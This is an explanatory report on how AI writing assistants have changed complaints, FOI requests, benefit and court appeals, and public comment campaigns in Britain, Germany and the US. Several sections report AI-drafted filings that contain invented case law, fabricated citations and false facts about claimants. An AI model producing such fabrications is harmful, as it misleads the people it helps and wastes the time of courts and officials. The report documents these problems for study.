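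Several of the bodies also had other reasons for a rise in complaints. Since October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, social housing tenants in England have been able to go directly to the Housing Ombudsman once their landlord's complaints procedure ends. Before that, they had to wait eight weeks or go through someone such as a councillor or MP. A chart of housing complaints that begins in 2023 would show the effects of that reform and of AI together. The Financial Ombudsman Service received a wave of complaints about hidden commission on car loans, many of them from claims management companies.

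The ICO, which handles complaints about FOI and data protection, is one of the dozen. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, reported that Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for FOI, told MPs he could not say definitively that AI was behind the massive increase in complaints to his office. His position is more cautious than that of many public bodies, and the ICO sees both the complaints and the correspondence that led to them.

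### What staff say about the letters

Officials' descriptions of what they read are more reliable. FOI staff have told the ICO that AI-written requests can be repetitive and contain unrelated comments or demands meant for someone else. If an officer asks the requester to clarify and the requester has an AI assistant reply, the officer may get another long and complicated email. Rosenbaum finds that the quality of AI requests has improved, but that they still tend to be wordy and to ask for similar material several times in slightly different ways.

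Staff also report invented law, such as ICO decisions and court cases that do not exist. In one case Rosenbaum describes, the ICO pointed out inaccurate statements in a request for an internal review, suggested that AI had produced them and advised the requester to check such material in future. An officer has to look up a false citation before rejecting it, which takes up the office's time even when the citation doesn't help the requester. There is no published count of these false citations.

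Politicians' staff have similar complaints. A senior caseworker for a Labour MP told the Guardian, in an interview summarised by Kommersant (2026), that AI-written mail had grown from a trickle in 2024 to an avalanche, and that half of the office's emails now involved AI. That figure is one person's impression, and staff are likely to notice bad AI letters more than good ones, because a constituent who uses an assistant to write a short, clear letter will just seem to write well.

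*The impact of AI on UK FOI requests*, by the blogger foimonkey, supports much of what staff say. It covers more than a million requests sent through WhatDoTheyKnow, the mySociety website where foimonkey was service manager. foimonkey trained a small language model to distinguish human-written requests from AI-written ones, using about 38,000 requests from the site's early years and about 13,000 that AI had written for the purpose. The model correctly classed 99.9% of the roughly 770,000 requests sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written. The share of requests it classed as AI-written rose steeply from early 2023.

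The flagged requests averaged 249 words, compared with 135 for requests from before ChatGPT. Recent requests that the detector classed as human averaged 160 words, so either people now write longer requests themselves or the detector misses some AI text. Its results on the older requests show that it rarely flags human writing, but they don't show how often it misses AI text that someone has edited or generated with a different model.

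Some evidence comes from the wording and scope of requests rather than from the detector. The phrase "statutory timeframe" appeared in 0.02% of requests from 2008 to 2023 and in 2.1% in the first half of 2025. Requests for five years of data more than doubled as a share of all requests, as did requests for "all documents" or "any and all" documents. More requests to Scottish authorities now cite the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which does not apply to them because Scotland has its own law.

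The website also supplies a standard greeting and ending. People used to leave these unchanged in about 94% of requests, but by the first half of 2025 that had fallen to 86%, apparently because people were pasting in complete letters. If AI explains the whole fall, at least 8% of requests came from an assistant. The true share is probably higher, since others will have pasted only the body of the letter.

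### Why a rising count is weak evidence about AI

There is good evidence that many people write requests with AI and that these requests are longer, but it is much less clear how many requests exist only because of AI. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests one year and 1,200 the next, and a perfect detector finds that AI wrote 300 of the 1,200. That result doesn't show how many requests AI added. If all 300 people would have written anyway, AI caused none of the increase. If none of them would have, AI added 300 requests, and requests from everyone else fell by 100 for some other reason.

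In Britain, many of the first people to write information requests with AI would probably have sent a request anyway. AI prose spread on WhatDoTheyKnow during 2023 and 2024, but requests to central government, excluding the National Archives, barely grew in 2024. The comparison is only suggestive, because the site's users are not typical of all requesters and many of their requests go to councils.

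Assistants may have increased the number of requests by proposing them. mySociety gives the example of the chatbot message "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?" A person who came for advice about a parking fine may leave with a complaint and an FOI request. This differs from making writing easier, because the person had not been thinking of writing.

According to Miller, around 12% of people in an ICO poll said they had made an FOI request because a generative AI tool prompted them to while they were researching something. The Scottish Information Commissioner describes the same finding as about one in eight recent requests, which is more plausible than 12% of all adults. Twelve percent of adults would be more than six million people, far more than could have made requests to British public bodies.

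If AI suggested one in eight of the 60,993 requests made in 2025 to bodies other than the National Archives, it prompted about 7,600 of them. Requests to those bodies rose by about 10,500, so AI's suggestions could account for nearly three quarters of the increase. This estimate is rough because the poll was not limited to central government, some requesters might have thought of FOI without help, and AI had probably prompted some requests in 2024 too. The estimate also leaves out people who had the idea themselves but would have given up without an assistant to write the letter.

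### How to measure AI's share

Each request on the website WhatDoTheyKnow belongs to an account, so researchers could use existing data to check whether AI-written requests come mostly from new users or from people who used to write their own. A rise in new users would suggest extra demand. foimonkey lists the source of these requests as an unanswered question, along with whether AI-written requests succeed less often and whether they more often ask for information that nobody holds.

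Researchers could also use dates when AI became available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to public services. The study of Change.org was able to measure the effect of a writing tool because Australia got it later than other countries. General chatbots arrived almost everywhere at once, but they sometimes go down for several hours. If people depend on them to write complaints, fewer complaints should arrive during those hours. Monthly figures like Rosenbaum's are too coarse to show this, so ombudsmen would have to release the time of each submission.

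A study of chatbot outages would also have to track complaints after service returned. When the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was temporarily unavailable in 2023, complaints fell, then surged when it returned. If complaints rebound in the same way after a chatbot outage, the dip shows only that people waited for their usual tool, not that they would never have complained without it. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for longer, about four weeks in April 2023, but few people were using it for official letters then.

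Comparing services would also help, since AI should increase submissions most where people must write a long argument. For example, a council could compare written complaints with reports of missed bin collections. If both rose by a third, AI probably would not explain most of the increase.

Scotland's Commissioner plans to survey freedom of information (FOI) staff about AI and will lead a project on its effects across Europe, according to the law firm MFMac's *FOI and AI* (2026). Staff can report how much time AI-written requests take, which counts of requests don't show, but they can't know whether the sender would have written without an assistant. To find out, public bodies would have to ask senders, perhaps through an optional question on the online form about whether an AI tool suggested the request, wrote it or did neither. Some people would hide their use of AI for fear of being taken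 less seriously, so the form would have to state that the answer would not affect the request.

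## Benefit appeals and tribunal claims

In theory, AI assistants should have one of their largest effects on benefit appeals, because the paperwork is hard and a claimant's income may depend on the result. Appeals end in a clear win or loss, so researchers could test whether an assistant helps people win, but nobody appears to have done so yet. The evidence so far covers how many people appeal, how long their documents are and how similar cases fare in US federal courts.

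### The steps of a British appeal

Personal independence payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose disability or long-term illness makes everyday life harder. It accounts for about two thirds of appeals to the social security tribunal, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (Rizzotti and Tomlinson, 2026), a report from the London-based Institute for Fiscal Studies. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives claimants points for difficulty with activities such as washing, cooking and walking, and pays those who reach a set total.

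A claimant who disagrees with the decision normally has one month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which a different official reviews the case. If the official does not change the decision, the claimant has another month to appeal to the tribunal, which charges no fee. DWP then sends its evidence to the tribunal and the claimant. At the hearing, a judge usually sits with a doctor and a disability specialist, and they ask the claimant about daily life.

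| Step | People, per 1,000 decided claims | Where an assistant lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| DWP refuses the claim | 571 | Explaining the decision and the right to challenge it |
| The claimant asks for reconsideration | 324 | Comparing the points with the official criteria, drafting the request, tracking the deadline |
| The claimant appeals | 105 | Setting out the grounds, summarising DWP's evidence |
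| The claimant wins | 68 | Suggesting practice questions, though the claimant has to answer the panel |

The numbers follow from Rizzotti and Tomlinson's rates for the 2025–26 financial year. They are approximate because the rates are based on events in the same year, not on the same people over time, and because some appeals end without a hearing.

Most people give up before the tribunal. At least 43% of those refused never ask for reconsideration. The true share is higher, since some of the 324 people who asked had received an award and wanted a larger one. Of those whose reconsideration changes nothing, 56% go no further, although 65% of appeals succeed. Nobody knows how many of the people who stop were entitled to more. Rizzotti and Tomlinson point out that reconsideration may screen out weak cases, but may also deter people with a reasonable chance. If those who stopped had appealed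 and won half as often as those who did appeal, 44 people per 1,000 would have won in addition to the 68 who did.

An assistant could help most of these people with the next letter, but it cannot shorten the wait. Social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 weeks in early 2013. Appealing can also be risky for someone who already has an award, because the tribunal can reduce it.

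### Whether AI has increased appeals in Britain

The PIP figures show little sign of an AI effect. The tribunal received 94,745 PIP appeals in 2019–20 and 86,820 in 2025–26, a fall of 8%, while applications rose by 9%. Scotland, which has about 8% of Great Britain's population, took over its own disability benefits in 2022 and is not included in the later figure, which could account for the whole fall.

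Among people whose decision was unchanged after reconsideration, the share who appealed fell from 52% in 2019–20 to 44% in 2025–26. Requests for reconsideration also fell, from 42% of decided claims to 32%. If the effort of writing had been the main obstacle, both shares should have risen as AI assistants spread, unless something else was discouraging people at the same time. The success rate of appeals fell from 76% to 65%. A surge in weak AI-written appeals is an unlikely explanation, because a smaller share of people were appealing.

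Comparing only two years doesn't show what happened between them. Appeals may have dropped during the pandemic and risen again after ChatGPT's release. Benefit appeals have reportedly risen by more than 60% since 2022, which could be consistent with the longer comparison because the rise would be measured from soon after the pandemic had disrupted both claims and appeals.

Appeals to other British tribunals have risen much more steeply. In early 2026, the tribunal for special educational needs received 4.3 times as many appeals as five years earlier, and the immigration and asylum tribunal received 2.7 times as many. Rizzotti and Tomlinson trace more than half of each increase since 2021 to growth in the applications that precede appeals, which are parents' requests to councils for support and asylum claims to the Home Office. More applications lead to more refusals, and therefore to more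 appeals.

Rizzotti and Tomlinson's detailed calculation for special needs starts in 2016–17. Since then, requests to councils have almost tripled, to 162,702, and appeals have grown from about 8 to 18 for every 100 requests. Rizzotti and Tomlinson attribute around 60% of the rise in appeals to the growth in requests and 40% to the higher appeal rate. The extra requests alone would have produced only a third of the increase, and the higher appeal rate alone less than a quarter. The rest comes from both rising together, and the 60/40 split depends partly on how one divides this joint effect.

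Assistants may have encouraged some of these parents to appeal, but the high success rate may have too, since about 99% of special-needs appeals that parents do not withdraw succeed at least in part. AI is less likely to have affected asylum applicants' decisions to appeal, because the share of refused applicants who appealed was about the same in 2025 as in 2017. Most of the growth in asylum appeals came from more claims and from the Home Office working through its backlog.

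These calculations show where the increase occurred, but they do not rule out AI as a cause. A parent can use an assistant to write the first request to the council as easily as the appeal, and the calculations would count that request as underlying demand. However, special-needs requests had been rising for years before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have started the trend.

### The surge in German social courts

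The evidence of an AI effect is stronger in Germany. A person who disagrees with a jobcentre's decision first files an objection with the jobcentre and can then bring a claim in a social court without paying court fees. Someone who cannot wait can make an urgent application. Schmitz and colleagues, whose dataset of 84 cases includes the social courts, report that some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

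The rise was much smaller across whole states. The table uses figures from Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), for North Rhine-Westphalia; Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*, for Saxony; and Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), for Hesse. The national figures come from Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026), which quotes a lawyers' association and two organisations that support claimants.

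| Area | Period | Cases counted | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2025 | Claims | +9% |
| Saxony | 2025 | Claims and urgent applications | +8% |
| Hesse | 2025 | Claims and urgent applications | +19% |
| Hesse | January to March 2026 | Claims and urgent applications | +46% |
| Germany | January to July 2026 | Claims against jobcentres | +19% |
| Germany | January to July 2026 | Urgent applications against jobcentres | +125% |

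Urgent applications have grown far faster than ordinary claims. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) reports that they rose by almost 60% in Baden-Württemberg, and n-tv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) describes a northern court where they more than doubled. In Hesse, urgent applications took 1.2 months on average in 2025, compared with 20.7 months for ordinary claims. AI assistants could easily cause the faster growth in urgent applications, because many claimants would not know that this route exists, and an assistant can tell them about it and draft the application in the same conversation.

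A claimant whose jobcentre has stopped all payments also has good reason to choose the urgent route. The organisations that Sell quotes say that jobcentres have become much harsher, that about a third of completed court cases in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and that mistakes or omissions by officials accounted for 51% of successful objections. These groups campaign for claimants. Their figures show that many challenges have merit, though not that jobcentres made more mistakes than before. Germany's stricter new rules on basic income support took effect only in July 2026, so they can't explain a rise that began in 2025.

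German officials disagree about AI's role in the courts' workload. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for claims because so many are written with AI, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). The president of Hesse's higher court attributes the number of cases to a weak economy and the cost of living, but says AI is making the cases longer. The federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings in other kinds of court.

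The breakdown by subject in Hesse fits both explanations. Cases about income support for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025, while cases about accident insurance did not rise. The higher court says that people on income support use AI especially often because they can rarely find a lawyer who will work for what the state pays. A weak economy also affects these people first.

The timing somewhat supports AI as a cause of the increase. New cases in Hesse were flat until early 2025, then rose year on year in every quarter. British information requests jumped in the same year, so a cause common to several countries, such as wider use of better assistants, is plausible.

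The courts had not slowed down much by the end of 2025. In Hesse they closed 8% more cases than the year before with the same number of judges' posts, and the backlog grew by only 2%. They also handled urgent cases slightly faster. New cases were still fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2020, so part of the strain comes from a return to volumes the courts used to handle. The first quarter of 2026 was harder, because new cases fell by only 3% from the quarter before, compared with 11% a year earlier.

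### Longer filings and invented law

Judges complain about the length and quality of submissions at least as much as about their number. Saxony's social courts have received claims of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News. In Hesse, judges have to read such documents in full and check the argument, and they often find factual errors and wrong references to case law. When a judge asks a question, the claimant may reply late and incompletely, with another long AI-written text containing new errors. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht adds that some people trust the AI's legal assessment more than the court's.

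In *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, Rath (2026) interviewed the president of Germany's highest social court, who warned that urgent applications written with AI could block the system. The judges' association NRV (2026) warns that claimants may wait longer because courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully too.

Nobody appears to have counted how many benefit appeals people lost or delayed because of invented citations. The best-known count covers courts of all kinds. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the Paris business school HEC, listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them American. The database includes mistakes by lawyers. It omits false citations that a judge ignored or missed, so it cannot show how often AI-written filings contain them.

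Invented law probably does the most damage in higher courts, where the argument is about law. KNOETZL's *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI-generated Appeal Short Shrift* (2026) describes an appeal with so many fabricated citations that it did not meet basic standards of legal argument. In a British benefit tribunal, a claimant can win without citing case law, and an invented fact is more dangerous than invented law. If an appeal letter states that a woman cannot walk 20 metres, and she tells the panel that she walks to the shop, the panel may doubt her true statements too.

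### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

The closest large study with data on individual cases is about courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from 2005 onwards, excluding those brought by prisoners. They looked at cases in which at least one side had no lawyer.

Cases in which someone had no lawyer made up about 11% of the total until 2022 and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases without a lawyer, while the number of defendants without one fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about level. This suggests that many of the new litigants would otherwise not have gone to court, though some may have given up lawyers who then took on other clients.

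The cases did not take longer to resolve, but they involved more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted entries in the court record, such as motions, replies and orders, during the first 180 days of each case. Cases without a lawyer averaged 16.9 entries before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

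Results changed little among cases that ended within 180 days.

| Result for the self-represented side | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Loss | 19% | 13% |
| Win | under 1% | under 1% |

These results did not become clearly worse, as they should have if easier filing had mainly brought in hopeless cases. The new cases were therefore probably about as strong as the old ones. But the table leaves out slower cases, and the data do not show how much settlements were worth.

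Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. They also ran 1,600 complaints through an AI detector, which flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and too few by people without a lawyer, so it shows that AI text is spreading through the courts but not how much of the new litigation depends on it.

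Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain the increase just as well. It cites growing household debt, weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, and an earlier rise in self-representation between 2008 and 2012. Weaker enforcement could well have led more people to sue without a lawyer in 2025. Debt is a less convincing explanation, because people who cannot pay their debts usually end up in court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. But most debt cases go to state courts, so federal data cannot fully test this explanation.

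One group of cases shows more directly how AI can bring people to court. Before 2022, about 45 people a year sued without a lawyer in the federal court in Vermont. In the 2024 fiscal year 1,121 did, nearly all of them immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. They had shared instructions online. In one guide, the writer described having Microsoft's Copilot draft the claim and paying a lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy present this as a case study and do not report how many applicants got a faster decision.

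### How far federal courts resemble benefit tribunals

The evidence on US benefit cases suggests the opposite. Federal courts hear the last stage of appeals against the Social Security Administration. Shah and Levy place these cases in a "complex" group in which self-representation barely changed. Their conclusion, however, lists benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases, which does not fit that classification. *The New Pro Se*, which uses much of the same data, found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

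Filing a case in a US federal court costs $405 unless the court waives the fee, and the complaint must meet legal standards before the court hears any evidence. A judge who reviews a Social Security refusal looks for legal errors in the existing record. British benefit tribunals, by contrast, are free, question claimants directly and can base their decisions on facts that no earlier official heard. German social courts also investigate the facts.

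In a federal court, a badly drafted complaint can end the case, so an assistant that improves the drafting might save it. In a benefit tribunal, a clumsy letter does less harm once the claimant is in front of the panel, and an assistant may help most by getting people to appeal. Results from one system are also a poor guide to the other because success rates differ so much. About 65% of PIP appeals succeed, while self-represented people win outright in under 1% of the federal cases.

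### Whether AI-assisted appellants win more

*The New Pro Se* is the closest study of outcomes that separates likely AI users from others. It compared free-form complaints with and without signs of AI prose, in civil rights cases and cases under various federal statutes. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest, even though the flagged ones cited more law. Flagged cases also more often ended at an earlier stage.

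AI drafting may not have caused the difference. People whom every lawyer has turned down may be more likely to use a chatbot. Newcomers may also make more procedural mistakes, with or without AI, and 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. Win rates can't be usefully compared because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side. The published rate implies that about three of those plaintiffs won.

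In an older experiment, Greiner and Pattanayak, whose work *The New Pro Se* cites, studied random offers of free representation by Harvard law students to people in actual unemployment benefit appeals. The offer had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, and it delayed the decision. Many people who did not get the offer found help elsewhere, which made an effect harder to detect. The judges in these hearings also asked questions, as British tribunals do, and may have drawn out the important facts without a representative's help. If so, an AI assistant might not add much at the hearing either.

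Several kinds of US benefit appeal look suited to AI tools. People who lose food stamps can ask for a hearing within 90 days, by telephone or in any clear written statement. Because the request is so easy to make, an assistant would help more by telling people that they can have a hearing than by drafting the request. It could also tell them that food stamps often continue if they ask before the cut takes effect, although they may have to repay them if they lose. Many people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, are in private plans and must appeal to their plan first. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance already draft appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Disability appeals depend heavily on medical records, which an assistant can organise but cannot supply.

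No published study appears to compare the results of Medicaid, food stamp or disability appeals made with and without an AI tool. Companies' statements about their own products are weak evidence. DoNotPay, which Schmitz and colleagues mention as advertising AI for making claims, sold a "robot lawyer" service. In 2024 it agreed to pay $193,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer.

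An advice charity could test whether an assistant helps people win benefits by offering it to a random half of those whose PIP reconsideration had failed and counting the awards in each half. It would have to include everyone who got the offer, even those who never appealed. If each half had 1,000 people, 437 might appeal without the assistant and 65% of them win, giving 284 awards. With the assistant, 600 might appeal and 58% win, giving 348 awards. That would be 64 more awards despite the lower success rate.

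## Investigations of AI-assisted comment campaigns

A proposed regulation can draw comments from thousands or even millions of people, and the officials who read them meet hardly any of the senders, whereas a tribunal hearing a benefit appeal can question the person concerned. Some campaign organisers have taken advantage of this by submitting comments in the names of people who never agreed to comment. Journalists, prosecutors and agency staff have investigated several such campaigns. They have sometimes established who sent the comments and who paid, but could rarely show whether AI wrote the comments or whether the campaign changed the decision.

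### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The largest known case took place before AI assistants existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The proposal drew about 22 million comments. The Pew Research Center analysed 21.7 million of them that year and found that only 6% had unique text. More than half gave a temporary email address or one that also appeared on other comments.

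New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign, funded by large broadband companies, to repeal net neutrality rules. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but nearly all of the firms invented people's consent or reused names and addresses they already had. James did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student used software to send 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

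Comparing Pew's count of repeated texts with James's count of false senders shows that repetition is poor evidence of fraud. About 4 million comments were genuine, but at most 1.3 million had a unique text, so at least about 2.7 million genuine comments used wording that someone else had supplied.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017, as it had proposed. Its chairman had favoured repeal from the start, and millions of fake comments were filed on each side, so the fake comments probably did not decide the result.

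### How agencies had treated mass campaigns

The FCC received an exceptional number of comments on net neutrality, more than the combined total for 62,432 rulemaking dockets (sets of documents) on Regulations.gov, the website where more than 200 US agencies collect comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments on those dockets. The FCC collects comments on its own website, so its comments are not part of that count.

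Large responses have become more common, however. Agencies published about 279,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine found that agencies had not opened more dockets. The growth came from a few rules that attracted huge organised responses. This growth began years before ChatGPT, so AI assistants did not start it, though they may be adding to it now.

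Agencies have usually treated a mass campaign as one argument with many signatures. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, often publishes a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones. *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, found that the EPA was generally less responsive to mass campaigns than to other comments. One likely reason is that campaign letters tend to express support or opposition, while companies and advocacy groups also send detailed submissions proposing specific changes, which an agency must either adopt or explain why it will not.

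If an organiser used AI to vary the letters so that software could not group them, staff would spend more time processing them. The organiser would not necessarily gain influence, because 5,000 versions of the same objection raise only one point for the agency to answer. Such a campaign is more likely to influence politicians, since they care how many voters object. The best-known case of suspected AI use involved a board with many politicians on it.

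### Southern California's vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board, which includes mayors and county supervisors, rejected two rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required 30% of manufacturers' sales to be zero-emission models from 2027, rising to 90% by 2036, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025). Manufacturers would have paid $50 or $100 for each gas appliance within the targets and $250 or $500 for each one beyond them. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Opponents said the rules would make heating unaffordable.

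Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for contacting officials. The Los Angeles Times revealed CiviClick's role in a February 2026 investigation, which appears in full in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Public records and district staff confirmed that more than 20,000 of the comments against the rules came through CiviClick. The district usually receives at most a handful of comments on an item.

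Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, the utility that led the opposition. That connection is a reason to investigate the campaign's funding, but it does not show where the money came from.

The number of messages is a little uncertain. At the time of the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported more than 14,000 comments, most of them against the rules. The later figure may include messages that staff had not yet counted, or may count an email sent to several board members more than once.

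CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. That rate is believable for a list of people who have supported other campaigns, so the volume alone is not evidence of fraud.

It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. CiviClick offers an AI tool that writes individual letters, and the first news reports suggested the campaign had used it. Clevinger has since denied this to the Los Angeles Times and in Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial.

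Even without the company's help, researchers could estimate roughly how much of the emails' text came from AI. The word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues used on bank complaints should work on 20,000 emails, if researchers also have comparable campaign letters from before ChatGPT. It would not show whether the people named had agreed to send the emails.

### The check on 172 names

District staff noticed that one of the messages thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. They also noticed that several came from the same CiviClick email address under different people's names. Campaign platforms often send messages on behalf of real supporters, so a shared address does not prove forgery.

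Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Three of the five people who replied (60%) denied sending a message, but five replies are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if those five were typical, the true share of false names could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not have been typical, since people who find a stranger's letter in their name have more reason to reply than people who remember sending one. Some of those who denied it may also have clicked a button on a website and forgotten. Across all 172 messages, the false share could range from about 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had really sent their message, to 99%, if none of them had. The district told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

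Later accounts made the result sound firmer. Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, wrote in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that a majority of those who responded had not submitted the comments. This was correct, but readers could not tell that the majority was three people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a coalition of local governments told state legislators that "many" people had denied sending messages.

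A telephone survey would give a much better answer. If the district reached 200 randomly chosen senders and 60% denied writing, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. CiviClick's records of when and how each person agreed would be better still, but a prosecutor might have to demand them. Nastri said in March 2026 that the district was considering verifying the comments more aggressively. Environmental groups had asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and state lawmakers made a similar request, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun.

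Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered false names by replying to emails sent through CiviClick in favour of a gas pipeline. The supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Replying personally is an easy check for a commissioner with a few dozen emails, but not for an agency with 20,000.

### Whether the messages changed the vote

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. A tie would not normally have passed them, so the messages changed the result only if at least two members who voted no would otherwise have voted yes.

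There is some evidence that the emails affected the board's decision. Unnamed insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". Carlos Rodriguez, a board member who voted no, said some constituents were ready to run him out of town over the rules, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, air board members who welcomed the result wrote that an effort to educate the public had defeated the rules, and that the air board had not voted down a regulation against its staff's advice in more than 25 years.

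This evidence does not separate the effect of the emails from other influences on the vote. Klink and CiviClick sell campaigns, so they benefit from a reputation for winning them. Supporters of the rules also have a reason to blame the emails, because a vote based on fake opposition is easier to challenge than one they lost fairly.

The board faced heavy pressure from other sources. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported before the vote that a coalition including Southern California Gas had already weakened and delayed the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board restricted gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban two years earlier. More than 200 people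 from both sides signed up to speak at the meeting.

Members who voted no mostly talked about cost. Janet Nguyen said the rules would punish the people the board served. V. Manuel Perez cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in his office's statement, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). Cost was also a main theme of the wider campaign against the rules. Members could have taken the argument from the emails, heard it from the gas company or a mayor, or already believed it.

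To find out whether the emails changed the outcome, an investigator would have to know how each member was leaning before they arrived. Earlier committee votes, internal correspondence and notes of meetings with staff might show this. The evidence would be strong if two members had supported the rules, received the emails and then told colleagues that the number of objections had changed their minds. Nobody has published such evidence, so the claim that the campaign defeated the rules is plausible but unproven.

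### The Bay Area emails

A dispute around San Francisco involved far fewer messages but clearer evidence of false names. The Bay Area Air District has rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that a software company sent at least 85 of the emails urging the district to study the costs further. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended a one-year delay.

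The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people named on the emails and found ten who said they had not sent them. If those ten emails are among the 85, at least 12% were falsely attributed. The Chronicle established more than the southern district did, partly because more people answered it.

Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron belongs to the council and could lose money if fewer homes use gas. Neither Chevron nor the council has explained what the payment was for, and it came after the emails that the Chronicle examined, which Takemura dates to 2025. The payment is therefore weak evidence that Chevron funded those emails.

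As in Southern California, the role of AI is unclear. The council's campaign used Speak4, a platform that advertises AI features, but the campaign says it did not use them. Nichols's column originally said it had, and the news agency that distributed the column issued a correction.

### Four different problems

News reports often describe these campaigns as "AI-generated fake comments". The phrase combines AI wording, large volume, false identity and hidden sponsorship, which can occur separately.

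| | Net neutrality, 2017 | Southern California, 2025 | Bay Area, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wording | No AI assistants yet | Suspected, but the company denies it | Suspected, but the campaign denies it |
| Volume | About 22 million | More than 20,000 | At least 85 |
| False identity | Nearly 18 million, according to James | Three denials among five replies | At least ten denials |
| Hidden sponsorship | Broadband companies funded one side | Nobody has disclosed who paid | A business group paid, with funding that is partly unexplained |

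AI wording alone does the least harm. A resident who asks an assistant to write an objection, reads it and sends it is still objecting, though the agency may have to deal with a longer letter or an invented statistic.

Large numbers of comments take up staff time and can cause staff to miss the one comment that contains new evidence. They can also mislead politicians and journalists who treat the number of messages as an opinion poll, even when every message is genuine, because only people whom a campaign has reached and persuaded will write. But successful public participation also produces large numbers of comments. Staff can limit the damage by grouping similar comments and reading the unusual ones closely.

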